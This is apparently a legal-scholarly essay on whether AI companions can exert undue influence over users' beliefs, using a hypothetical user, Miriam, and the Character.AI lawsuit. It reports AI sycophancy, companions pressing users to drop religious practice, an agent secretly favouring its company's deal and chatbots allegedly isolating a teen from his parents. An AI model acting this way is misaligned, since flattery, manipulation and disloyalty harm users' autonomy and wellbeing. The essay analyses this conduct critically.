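In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel, sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more.

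Rathje and colleagues tested chatbots' effect on opinions more directly in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made participants more extreme in their political views and more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed made their views less extreme.

Neither study involved religion or people with a long-standing companion, so the effect on deep commitments could be smaller, particularly for someone who is already certain. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' experiments suggests that flattery also varies a great deal between models. Still, people have far more reason to return to a system that agrees with them, and providers have a reason to build one. Agreement is therefore probably a more common influence than challenge, though nobody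 has counted how often companions support or challenge religious beliefs.

A sycophantic companion's agreement is poor evidence. Suppose it agrees with 90% of a user's correct opinions and 80% of her mistaken ones. If she is 50% sure of something and it agrees with her, she should become only about 53% sure, because

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

A user who takes a companion for an independent friend may treat its agreement as much stronger evidence than it is. Manzini and colleagues suggest that a humanlike manner can give the impression that a system could have disagreed when in practice it never would.

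Reinforcing a belief can be part of undue influence. On the reading of the facts most generous to the pastor in *Quek*, he only shared his parishioner's belief about what God wanted. A companion could do something similar by continuing to agree with a user who thinks God has told her to stop taking her medicine, even if it never pressed her to stop.

This objection weakens the claim of coercion further, since a companion that agrees with a user gives her nothing to refuse. But it does not excuse a companion that threatens to withdraw its warmth. Months of agreement may even make a later challenge more powerful. A user who has never heard her companion disagree may assume it has a very good reason when it finally does, and if she has come to rely on its approval, losing that approval will be a shock.

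Users may be slow to notice this kind of influence. Participants in a study by Rathje and colleagues saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that disagreed as highly biased. If companion users judge the same way, Miriam might complain about the message telling her to give up the Sabbath, but probably not about the weeks in which the companion agreed with everything she said about her Saturdays.

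## Can software exert undue influence, and who answers for it?

In the undue influence cases described so far, one person gained influence over another. Miriam's companion may have no intentions, and nobody at the company that runs it has met her. Whether this would defeat a claim of undue influence depends on what makes influence undue, which lawyers have argued about for thirty years.

### Impaired judgement, exploitation or a failed relationship

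Peter Birks and Nyuk Yin Chin argued in a 1995 essay that undue influence is about the weaker party. In their view, her consent is defective because she depends on the other person too heavily to look after her own interests when she deals with him, even if he has done nothing wrong. Birks and Chin would have moved the cases about threats into the separate law of duress.

Rick Bigwood replied the following year that courts act because the stronger party has exploited his influence, or cannot show that he hasn't. Exploitation can be passive, as when he accepts a gift he should have discouraged. Mindy Chen-Wishart wrote in 2006 that neither impaired consent nor wrongdoing explained the cases by itself. On her account, a person trusted with someone else's welfare ought to protect it, and a transaction that leaves the other person badly off suggests that the trusted person has abused the relationship.

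All three theories can explain *Quek v Beggs*, because the parishioner depended on her pastor, he accepted her gifts, and he should have been looking after her. The theories lead to different conclusions when the person who benefits seems blameless.

### A neighbour and a bank manager

In 1998 Susan Osborn found Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, clinging to the railings outside an Essex supermarket. She took him home, and over the next year and a half she did his shopping, cooked for him and visited him in hospital. He offered her his savings more than once, and she politely said nothing. In September 1999, when he was back in hospital, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money, and she did so with her son's help.

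The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) records that the gift came to £297,005, about 92% of Mr Pritler's liquid assets. Selling the investments also exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000, when he had about £27,000 left in the bank. Mrs Osborn never told him the total or what he would have left. He died that November, and a cousin sued.

The trial judge upheld the gift because he believed Mr Pritler had wanted to make it, but the Court of Appeal ordered Mrs Osborn to return the money. Sir Martin Nourse quoted Lord Justice Cotton's explanation in *Allcard* that courts intervene in such cases "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed", but as a matter of public policy. The gift could stand only if Mr Pritler had made it after full, free and informed thought.

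Sir Martin added that the gift would still have been set aside if Mrs Osborn's conduct had been faultless. Mitchell (2002), in a note on *Hammond v Osborn*, contrasted this with the House of Lords' frequent references to wrongfulness in *Etridge*. Mrs Osborn's conduct was not faultless, since she twice lied to the family's solicitor that she had no papers relating to the estate. But she told those lies after Mr Pritler's death, so they could not have affected his decision to give her the money.

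A year later, in *National Commercial Bank (Jamaica) Ltd v Hew* (2003), the Privy Council took a different approach. Stephen Hew, a 74-year-old builder, was close to his bank manager and had long wanted to borrow a million pounds. In 1989 the manager approved an overdraft of three million Jamaican dollars for him to develop some land. The project failed, and by 2000 the bank was claiming more than 137 million dollars. The Jamaican courts set the loan aside after finding that Hew had trusted the manager.

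The Privy Council accepted the finding of trust, though it saw little evidence for it, but found no undue influence. Lord Millett said that equity, the body of law to which the doctrine belongs, saves people "from being victimised by other people", not from their own folly. Influence, however great, is undue only if the person who has it abuses it to gain an unfair advantage. The bank had lent money for a project that Mr Hew proposed and had asked for it back with interest.

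The results of the two decisions are compatible, although the decisions seem to rest on opposite theories. Mrs Osborn received nearly all of a sick man's savings for nothing, while the bank received what it would have wanted from any borrower. "Abuse" can refer to a person's state of mind or to what that person gains. If the second is enough, a person can abuse someone's trust unintentionally, by taking far too much without checking that the giver understands.

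English courts have continued to apply *Hammond*. According to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the Court of Appeal followed it in 2004 in a dispute over a man's gift of his house to his sister, and repeated that a recipient need not have acted wrongfully. The Privy Council commented on the presumptions again in *Nature Resorts v First Citizens Bank* (2022). *Undue Reticence on Undue Influence*, a note on that case, criticises the Privy Council's approach because it "arguably raises almost as many questions as it answers".

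### What if the influencer has no intentions?

The companion's remark about the Sabbath involved no transaction. Suppose instead that it tells Miriam it is afraid of forgetting her, and she pays the provider £2,000 for a lifetime plan sold with a promise to preserve the companion's memory.

For Birks and Chin, a court would ask whether Miriam had come to depend on the companion so much that she could not judge the purchase for herself. It would not matter whether the companion was afraid or even capable of fear. Nor would the question be settled by the fact that Miriam knew it was software. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion*, thinks users may never fully give up the idea that a companion is "authentic or real".

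Miriam would not have to be frail, either. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) describes a hypothetical ordinary man who starts drinking heavily after a trauma and becomes attached to a Replika bot. The law tends to protect fixed groups, such as children and people with disabilities, and can fail to protect someone whose circumstances have made him vulnerable for a few months.

This theory extends to software most easily, but it would let Miriam undo a purchase even from a provider that had behaved well. That seems fair if the provider only has to refund her, since it would lose a sale she never properly agreed to. Making a blameless provider pay damages would be much harder to justify.

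Under Bigwood's theory, someone must have exploited Miriam. The companion has no use for her £2,000, but the provider does. Miriam would have a good case if the provider had tested the line about forgetting, found that lonely users paid, and kept it for that reason. Her case would be weaker if the model had produced the line by chance and nobody at the company knew. If every customer pays £2,000 for the same plan, the provider could also rely on *Hew* to argue that it took no unfair advantage of her.

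Chen-Wishart's approach would require a court to decide how the companion should have treated Miriam. The standard is easy to identify for a solicitor, whose job is to protect her client, but less clear for a product that the provider sells as a friend. Friends may ask each other for money, but a decent friend would not frighten Miriam into paying.

Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, apply the doctrine directly to AI companions. In their abstract, they raise the possibility of undue influence "via AI" and note that courts have generally applied the doctrine to dealings between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. On this description, the companion is the means by which someone else influences the user. Their title also includes assistants, which may influence people through expertise and personal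 data without any affection.

Treating the companion as the provider's means of influence works well if the provider chose the message. But a provider might train a model only to be warm and keep conversations going, and then find that it discourages users from keeping the Sabbath. The provider set those goals but did not choose the advice, and might have forbidden it if asked.

Some lawyers would therefore look at how the software behaves. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the AI a legal person. On an approach like this, a companion that raised the Sabbath every week and changed tactics whenever Miriam resisted would look more intentional than one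 that made a stray remark while discussing a recipe.

Evidence of that kind would help Miriam prove that someone or something had influenced her. A court would still have to decide who should pay, since an AI companion has no money and cannot be shamed.

### User, system and provider

Miriam's conversations involve three parties: Miriam, the system she talks to, and the provider. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that this arrangement is morally objectionable even if the system behaves well, because the provider can rewrite how the companion treats her and she cannot hold the provider to account within the relationship.

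Lange thinks the norms of friendship depend on three conditions: each friend's contributions come from that friend, no outsider can decide how either friend behaves, and no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship continues. An AI companion meets none of these. Its provider sets its personality, can change that personality without the companion's consent, and can replace the model overnight with another that inherits all of Miriam's old conversations.

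He contrasts this with a nanny. Parents can set her duties and sack her, but they cannot make her a colder person. Replika's maker made a change of this kind in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play and users found their companions distant. OpenAI did the reverse in April 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT far more flattering.

In Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides under a balcony and gives Christian the words to woo Roxane. Lange points out that telling Roxane would not solve the problem. She could not hold Christian to words that were not his, and what she said to Christian would not reach Cyrano. Similarly, Miriam could complain to the companion about a change in its manner. It might apologise eloquently, but it did not make the change and cannot promise to prevent another.

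Lange's argument applies directly to moral influence, although he does not discuss religion. A tactless friend can discourage one person from keeping the Sabbath, but a provider could make a million companions slightly less enthusiastic about religion on the same night. Each user would see only that her own companion's attitude had changed, and some would probably take the new attitude for a friend's considered opinion.

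The provider's power to end the relationship matters too. If the provider doubled its price or demanded broad rights over users' conversations, a dependent user would have to accept or lose the companion, even if the companion itself was affectionate throughout. Her position would be a little like Ms Thorne's when her fiancé told her there would be no wedding unless she signed.

According to Lange, a provider that deliberately encourages people to rely on a companion takes on obligations to them. He compares the provider to a financial firm that scripts its advisers' friendly calls. A firm that wins clients' trust this way cannot escape responsibility through a clause denying any special relationship. He applies a weaker version of the argument to general-purpose assistants when the provider can foresee that people will use them as companions and allows it.

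When he calls the design wrong, he means only that there is a weighty reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. Even so, he moves rather quickly from what users feel to what they are entitled to expect. A user who has read that her companion may change next month may still feel betrayed when it does, but it is less obvious that the provider has wronged her.

A provider that can rewrite a companion can also repair it. OpenAI reversed the flattering update within days. If companions were telling people to give up their religion, users would be better off with a provider that could stop this the same day it found out. Lange would let providers keep this power, but he wants independent review and advance notice of changes to established relationships. Urgent corrections would need an exception.

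The three-party structure also creates a legal puzzle. A claimant must normally show that she trusted the person who benefited, but Miriam trusts the companion and may have no opinion of the provider, or a low one. If courts treated the two as separate, the party with influence over her would not be the party that received the money.

### Holding the provider to an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, avoid this puzzle by treating AI programs as agents that act for people and companies. They think a company should answer for its software much as an employer answers for what its staff do at work.

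Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than ask what it really intended. The law already holds people to standards of reasonable care whatever they were thinking, and it sometimes treats them as having intended the results of what they did. The companies behind a program would have to take reasonable care in designing, training and running it. If the program did the work of a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act loyally for another person, the company would owe the highest standard of care.

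Their guiding idea is that nobody should owe less care because they have replaced a person with a machine. This works well when software replaces a solicitor or a therapist. But Miriam's companion replaces a friend, and the law requires very little of friends. Holding the provider to the standard of a friend would therefore give her no claim.

Ayres and Balkin also defend objective standards against the worry that such standards discourage speech. American courts sometimes require proof of a speaker's state of mind because people who fear being sued may keep quiet. Software doesn't fear lawsuits, but its provider does. A company that might have to pay for every careless remark about religion would probably stop its companions from discussing the subject, even with users who badly wanted to.

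Several companies may have contributed to a single remark by a companion. One may train the underlying model, another adapt it, and a third run the app. Ayres and Balkin would make each responsible for its own part, as with the makers of a product's components. That is fair in principle, but Miriam would have trouble finding out which company had caused the companion to speak so confidently about her Saturdays.

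### Loyalty to the user

A fiduciary duty would demand more than reasonable care. The English case *De Wind v Wedge* describes undue influence as part of the courts' wider power to prevent abuses of trust, which is also why fiduciaries have traditionally had to prove that they acted properly. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that such duties can apply to the company that deploys an AI system, and that courts can impose them without new legislation.

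Marks agrees with Ayres and Balkin on including fiduciary standards, but objects that they assume an answer to the main question of when those standards apply. To answer it, he would look at how a company markets and designs a system, what the system says about itself, and how people actually rely on it. A companion could create a fiduciary duty by inviting a user, in conversation, to trust it. The company would then owe that user loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system had taken on, and could not disclaim these duties in standard terms of service.

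A duty of loyalty would bar the company from exploiting a user's emotional reliance or secretly profiting at her expense. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user asks an AI agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds one at $425 but buys another at $450 because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would be disloyal, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* also recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare.

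Anyone can check whether the agent served the shopper, because she has said what she wants, but Miriam never told her companion what she wanted from her religion. If loyalty means promoting her best interests, the provider would have to decide whether keeping the Sabbath is good for her, and companies are no better placed than courts to decide that. A narrower duty, which forbids the provider to let its own profit shape what the companion tells her about the Sabbath, would not require the provider to take a position on religion.

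Fiduciary law also has a remedy that suits Miriam's case. A court cannot restore a belief, but it can make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profit from the disloyalty, even if the other person lost no money. If a provider trained companions to discourage days of rest because users then talked more, a court could in principle take what the provider earned from the extra conversations. Miriam would still have to prove why the provider trained them that way, and the evidence would be in the provider's files.

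Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes building loyalty into the product, which he calls fiduciary design. An AI adviser would disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and put the user's wellbeing ahead of prolonging conversations. Miriam's companion might have to add, "The company that runs me earns more if you talk to me on Saturdays." This disclosure would help her judge the advice.

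Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot be loyal by saying that the duty can fall on the company, and that few tools offer guidance on every part of a person's life. He finds autonomy a harder problem, because an adviser devoted to a user's interests may start overruling her. He wants the adviser to challenge harmful impulses gently without becoming a moral authority, and admits that drawing the line will take judgement. The companion that made the remark about the Sabbath could cite the same principle in its defence, since it had heard for weeks that the user was lonely.

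### The provider's duty to its shareholders

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal by Balkin to treat online platforms as fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to the company's shareholders, and cannot also put users first if shareholders profit from keeping users hooked.

Marks responds by limiting the duty to particular deployments, such as a companion that the company presents as a confidant. The company would not owe the duty to all its users. This narrows the conflict but doesn't remove it, because for a company that sells only companions, that deployment is its entire business.

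A better reply is that shareholders are not entitled to profits made by breaking the law. A bank that manages customers' trusts has shareholders, but its directors cannot excuse stealing from a trust by saying that it increased the dividend. If courts or legislators imposed a duty of loyalty on providers, the providers' directors would have to comply with it as they do with tax law.

Even with a legal duty, providers would still have a commercial incentive to encourage dependence. Erickson accepts that honest disagreement and refused requests may reduce engagement in the short term, though he hopes that trust will make up for this later. If a clingy design earned a provider £10 million a year and lawsuits cost it £1 million, the legal duty would change little. People who depend on a companion may also be especially reluctant to sue the company that can switch it off.

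### Lessons from family law

In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, Huntington accepts that a companion does not love its user back, but argues that people experience the relationship as real and that the law should respond to the vulnerability this attachment creates. In an earlier draft, *AI Companions and Family Law*, she argues that ordinary consumer law is not enough, because people do not treat a companion like software that prepares a presentation.

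Family law offers two justifications for regulating companions. The state has an interest in supporting good relationships and dealing with abusive ones, which often requires shifting power towards the weaker party. Huntington sees the same imbalance of power between users and technology companies. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she says that people who feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". Regulators might therefore ask whether a design lets users detach and guards against coercive intimacy.

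She also says that family law may not be a perfect match and that she does not want courts to treat chatbots as spouses. Doing so could hurt users, because English courts do not automatically presume influence between spouses. If a court treated Miriam's companion like a husband, it might find her £2,000 payment easier to explain.

The analogy is also weak where two people's interests compete. Family courts have to consider both spouses, each of whom may need a home or want to see the children. A companion probably needs nothing, and the provider's interest is commercial. A regulator could therefore protect Miriam's freedom to leave without weighing it against the companion's feelings, even if the companion often mentioned them.

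## How would the legal test sort particular conversations?

A judge examining a suspicious gift asks "how the intention was produced", a phrase from 1807 that the House of Lords repeated in *Etridge*. One can ask the same about a change of belief. Suppose Miriam stops keeping the Sabbath three weeks after her AI companion tells her to. She has no gift to reclaim, but a regulator or a cautious provider could still review her conversations using a judge's questions.

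### From gifts to beliefs

A reviewer would first ask whether there was a relationship of influence, meaning that Miriam trusted the companion, or depended on it, so much that she tended to go along with whatever it suggested. Her messages would show what she confided, whether she ever checked its advice, and perhaps whom else she talked to. Undue influence can be presumed only if there was such a relationship. According to a passage quoted in *De Wind v Wedge*, the presumption allows a claimant to win even though actual undue influence "may never have occurred".

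The reviewer would also ask whether the change calls for explanation. The reviewer could ask whether it would puzzle someone who knew Miriam well, since a belief can't be measured by size as a gift can. Three weeks is quick for a woman who would refuse double pay for a Saturday shift, but the change is less surprising if she has been unhappy about Saturdays since her divorce.

The best comparison is with Miriam's own earlier reasons. Allen worries that judges who look for "ordinary motives" may overlook religious ones. A reviewer with no religion might likewise think giving up the Sabbath needs no explanation, and a devout reviewer might think nothing could explain it.

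A further clue is whether the provider gains. A court doesn't require the stronger party to have profited, but Lord Nicholls described abuse of trust as preferring one's own interests. If Miriam uses the companion on Friday nights as well as the other six, her use goes up by a sixth, and it could rise much further if she leaves her congregation and has Saturdays free. A provider that charges a flat fee may not gain much from those hours, since it has to pay for the computing power, but a lonelier customer is less likely to cancel. The reviewer shouldn't wait for users to complain. De Freitas and colleagues think companies will be most tempted by manipulative tactics that users barely notice, because cruder ones provoke a backlash.

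Miriam could get independent advice from her sister or her rabbi. The rabbi is not neutral about the Sabbath, but he is independent of the companion, which is what matters in law. A second chatbot from the same provider would not be independent. To help, an adviser would need to know about the lonely Saturdays as well as the Friday dinners.

Miriam might ignore the advice. Allen describes two views of what happens when someone does. On the first, independent and relevant advice can rebut the presumption even if the person rejects it. On the second, the presumption is almost impossible to rebut unless the person follows the advice. The second view would work very badly for beliefs, because most rabbis would advise Miriam to keep the Sabbath, and she could then hardly ever show that she had given it up freely.

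### Would she endorse the change after time away?

English law does not formally require a person to endorse her decision later, but time still matters. Miss Allcard lost her claim because she waited too long to bring it after she was free of the influence. In *Wright v Carter* (1903), about a client's gift to his solicitor, Lord Justice Vaughan Williams said that the presumption of influence lasts as long as the relationship, or until the influence has clearly ended. By analogy, Miriam's approval of the change counts for less while she is still talking to the companion every night.

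Some evidence supports discounting approval that users give at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a general-purpose assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average.

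Some users did regret sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me". Such regret comes easily because they can reread the message and someone has usually replied to it, whereas a changed conviction leaves no such record. Sharma and colleagues suggest that small distortions can build up, much as people "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades, and a study of single conversations can't detect that.

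In a test of endorsement, Miriam might go a month without the companion. Someone would then tell her whatever is known about why it sent the message, including what the provider stood to gain, and ask whether she would still give up the Sabbath. The disclosure matters because she might be content with her decision only while she thinks a disinterested friend prompted it.

The result would depend on how Miriam spent the month. David Molko gave up the Unification Church after three days with deprogrammers, whereas a member in *Katz* spent four days away thinking about it and went back. Miriam would probably miss the Sabbath after a month of her congregation's dinners, but she might not after a month with friends who go out on Friday nights.

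The test could also wrongly classify ordinary influence as undue. Miriam might not have endorsed the Sabbath after a month away from everyone who keeps it, but that wouldn't show that her congregation had unduly influenced her, because most people's deepest commitments rely on company. People also regret decisions they made freely, so answering "no" to the test is weak evidence of undue influence. Allen warns that former believers could use the doctrine as a "generous and unjust returns policy" for their gifts.

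A "yes" is better evidence that the new view is her own, provided she can still easily go back. If her friends have stopped inviting her on Fridays, she may find it less painful to say she was right to leave than to admit she left for nothing.

### Five versions of Miriam's case

In each version below, Miriam changes her practice within three weeks. The assistant starts out fixing her spreadsheets. The religious body's companion tells her, "Your sister's kitchen isn't really kosher. I think you should stop eating there." The table gives the most likely answers.

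| | Companion, uninvited | Companion, asked for its honest view | Assistant, uninvited | Assistant she confides in, uninvited | Religious body's companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a relationship of influence? | Arguably | Arguably | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Does the change call for explanation? | Yes | Less, as she already had doubts | Yes | Yes | Only if it is drastic |
| Does the provider gain? | Yes, more use | Yes, more use | Hardly | Perhaps, a loyal customer | Yes, a more committed member |
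| Did she have independent counsel? | Available, but she may not have sought it | More likely, as she was seeking opinions | Available, but less important | Available, but she may not have sought it | Less likely if she sees less of her sister |
| Would she endorse the change after time away? | Uncertain | More likely | Likely, if a reason persuaded her | Uncertain | Likely, if she stays among believers |
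| Is there a presumption of undue influence? | Arguable | Weak | No | Arguable | Yes, perhaps too easily |

The companion's uninvited challenge is a close case because Miriam has other people to turn to. A user who had dropped her friends and asked the companion about every decision would have a much stronger claim. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that Miriam had discussed the decision with her sister or had been planning since January to give up the Sabbath. If she ignored the message, the provider would have no change to explain.

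Asking for an honest view weakens the case against the companion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people sometimes find influence acceptable when they expect it. It also warns that intimacy may give an assistant more scope for unwarranted influence, so the invitation doesn't rule out undue influence. Lord Justice Bowen likewise thought Miss Allcard's original intention didn't settle her case, because the court should look at her condition when she made the gift. If Miriam asked for the companion's opinion after weeks of complaining to it, its "honest view" might also be little more than a restatement of her complaints.

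If the spreadsheet assistant sends the message, there is no relationship of influence. Even if her friends are astonished that she gave up the Sabbath over two sentences, a surprising change is not enough by itself. She would have to prove actual pressure or rely on some other wrong, such as deception.

The result changes if Miriam has come to confide in that assistant, because the legal test then treats it as a companion, however it is marketed. The House of Lords noted in *Etridge* that a bank does not normally have this kind of influence over a customer, but in exceptional cases it may. An assistant can gain such influence too. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked Claude for permission to make basic decisions and told it "you know better than me". They also found Claude confidently judging people it knew only from the user's account, calling them toxic or narcissistic.

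The religious body's companion raises the presumption most easily. A court might well presume that a religious body advising through software had influence, as it would with any other spiritual adviser. Miriam knew whose companion it was, and people are seldom surprised when a believer becomes stricter. But following this advice would also mean missing the dinners at which her sister might disagree with it.

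The case law on gifts is strict. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna Inc* (2002), an Australian case that Allen describes, a woman gave her family home to the founders of a Hare Krishna community after reading scriptures about giving. The founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The judge saw no sign of exploitation but still found undue influence. If a reviewer applied the same standard to beliefs, a religious body that behaved well might have to justify every follower who became more devout. That would be too strict, because encouraging people to live by a religion is much of what religious bodies are for.

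### An allegation from Texas

The Texas mother who told the Senate about her son's loss of faith had already sued. The complaint in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) identifies her as A.F. and her son, who has autism, as J.F. The complaint contains allegations, not findings. J.F. began using Character.AI at 15, in about April 2023, without his parents' knowledge. Until then he had attended church with his family on Sundays and youth activities there on Wednesdays. His mother alleges that chatbots cited Bible passages to convince him that Christians are sexist and hypocritical. She also alleges that he stopped going to church and says he does not believe in God.

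A.F. went further in her written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), and blamed the chatbots for his disbelief in God. The complaint's section on the church reports his disbelief but does not describe a chatbot arguing for it. He might have lost his faith because of the remarks about Christians, or for reasons of his own.

If the allegations are true, several of the answers point to undue influence. Characters told a lonely boy that they adored him, and one talked him out of showing his parents that he had been hurting himself, so he lost the advice of the people best placed to help. The chatbots also described his parents' screen-time limits as abuse. A provider that earns more from longer conversations would gain if he ignored those limits, and the complaint alleges that the product's design puts long conversations ahead of safety.

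The other answers are less clear. Many teenagers stop going to church, and J.F. also lost twenty pounds and began having panic attacks around that time, so it is hard to say what affected his faith. The complaint calls the chatbots sycophantic but also denies that their responses grew naturally out of his own thinking. If he brought up his doubts himself, the Bible passages might have been closer to agreement than to an uninvited challenge.

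We also do not know whether J.F. endorses the change. His mother found the app in November 2023, and more than a year later he still said he did not believe in God. If he had been off the app all that time, his disbelief may be his own. But he was also seriously ill, which is a bad time to reconsider a religion. Both accounts of his lost faith also come from his mother.

The family did not claim undue influence. They sued mainly over defective design, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The complaint treats the church as a support network that J.F. lost, so a court could consider the harm without deciding whether he was right about God. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to underage users, according to Law360, which lists the news on its page for this case. A court is therefore unlikely to rule on what the chatbots did to J.F.'s faith.

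### Where the translation fails

A belief can't be returned the way a house can. The provider could tell Miriam how the message came about and stop its companion from raising the subject again. But if the provider instructed the companion to talk her back into keeping the Sabbath, it would be influencing her a second time. Even if she wanted her old conviction back, she might not be able to recover it.

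A gift also has a date, so a judge can ask what the giver's situation was on the day she signed. Beliefs often change too gradually to be dated this way. Suppose Miriam begins answering messages on Saturday afternoons in March, drives to her sister's in May and is shopping on Saturdays by August. Each step has an ordinary explanation, and under Lord Justice Lindley's rule for small gifts, she would need some proof of actual influence for each one. A companion that influenced her gradually could therefore change her life without ever raising the presumption. Comparing March with August would show the whole change, but over those five months she will also have read books, talked to friends and got used to being divorced, any of which might have contributed to it.

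Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes a similar political scenario, in which a companion gradually reinforces one ideology until its user's views become more intolerant. Lawyers who analysed the scenario with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to find an effective way for the user to get redress. UK data rights entitle her to general information about how a company processes her data, but not to an account of how the companion behaved in her case. Relying on the companion too much might even weaken her claim, because she may be legally expected to have protected herself.

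It is also unclear whether the burden of proof should follow the rule for gifts or the stricter one for wills. *In CASE you missed it…*, a summary of the law for will-writers, notes that merely changing a will-maker's judgement is not undue influence. Under that rule, almost every complaint about a companion's moral persuasion would fail, because the user would be complaining about a changed judgement.

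The rule for gifts has the opposite fault of applying to too many people. Suppose that 1,000 companion users give up a religion in a year, 50 of them because of undue influence. If the presumption applies to 90% of those 50 and 30% of the other 950, it will cover 45 people whom a companion unduly influenced and 285 whom it did not. Only about one in seven of the people covered would have been unduly influenced. Judges accept some risk of error with gifts as a matter of public policy, as in *Hammond v Osborn*, and a recipient who wrongly loses only has to return money. With a change of religion, a mistake would mean officially doubting someone's sincere account of her own beliefs, as the Greek courts did with airman Kafkas.

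The provider holds most of the evidence. J.F.'s parents could copy only a fraction of his chats, and they allege in their complaint that the defendants have the rest. Once a user had shown that she relied on the companion and changed abruptly, a reasonable compromise would require the provider to produce the messages and explain why it designed the companion as it did. If the provider refused, a reviewer could assume the worst about its conduct. But the provider should not have to prove that she formed her new belief freely, since it could do that only by subjecting her private life to examination.

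## What would protect dependent users, and do present rules provide it?

Most of the new laws on AI companions would not apply to the message Miriam received. They deal with suicide, children, sexual content and people who mistake software for a human, and Miriam is an adult who knows she is talking to software. A New York law for under-18s comes closest to protecting users' beliefs, because from January 2027 it will bar chatbots from giving them personal opinions on any subject.

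### Companion laws in California and New York

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), was signed in October and covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship with her. The operator must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. It must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must give them some protection from sexual material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

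A provider could obey all these rules and still tell Miriam to stop keeping the Sabbath. An earlier version of the bill went slightly further. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, it restricted unpredictable rewards, which also help keep people at slot machines, and required regular outside audits. Legislators dropped both provisions. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so Miriam could still sue for undue influence if she had grounds.

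In September 2026 California replaced operators' duties towards minors with stricter ones, known as Adam's Law. Most apply from July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming that its relationship with a child gives it a special understanding of her, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship. The companion also must not discourage her from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns.

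These rules would have covered some of what the Texas mother alleges, such as the chatbot discouraging her son from confiding in his parents, but probably not the remarks about Christians. They might protect a child who keeps the Sabbath better than one who goes to church, because a weekly day without a phone is a break from the app. An operator can avoid checking ages by giving every user the child protections, which would also benefit Miriam, but a company that sells adult romance is unlikely to do so.

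The first of New York's two companion laws, in force since November 2025, resembles SB 243. The New York State Legislature's *Notifications* requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, find it unclear whether this exclusion covers ChatGPT. If it does, the law does not protect many of the people who have come to confide in an assistant.

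Governor Hochul signed the second law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It applies to nearly any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation. It bans outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", whether or not the user asked for them. It also bans flattery, any suggestion of a personal relationship, and encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from people. The chatbot may not use personal information that the user gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Operators must apply these rules to each user until they have established that the user is an adult.

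If Miriam were sixteen, a chatbot that told her "I think you should stop keeping them" would break this law. "People who keep these rules are often lonely" might not break it, because it is phrased as a fact. The ban's merit is that it treats religions alike, since a chatbot couldn't tell her either to keep the Sabbath or to give it up. But if a teenager asked whether his church is right to condemn his gay brother, the chatbot could give him only information and arguments, not an opinion.

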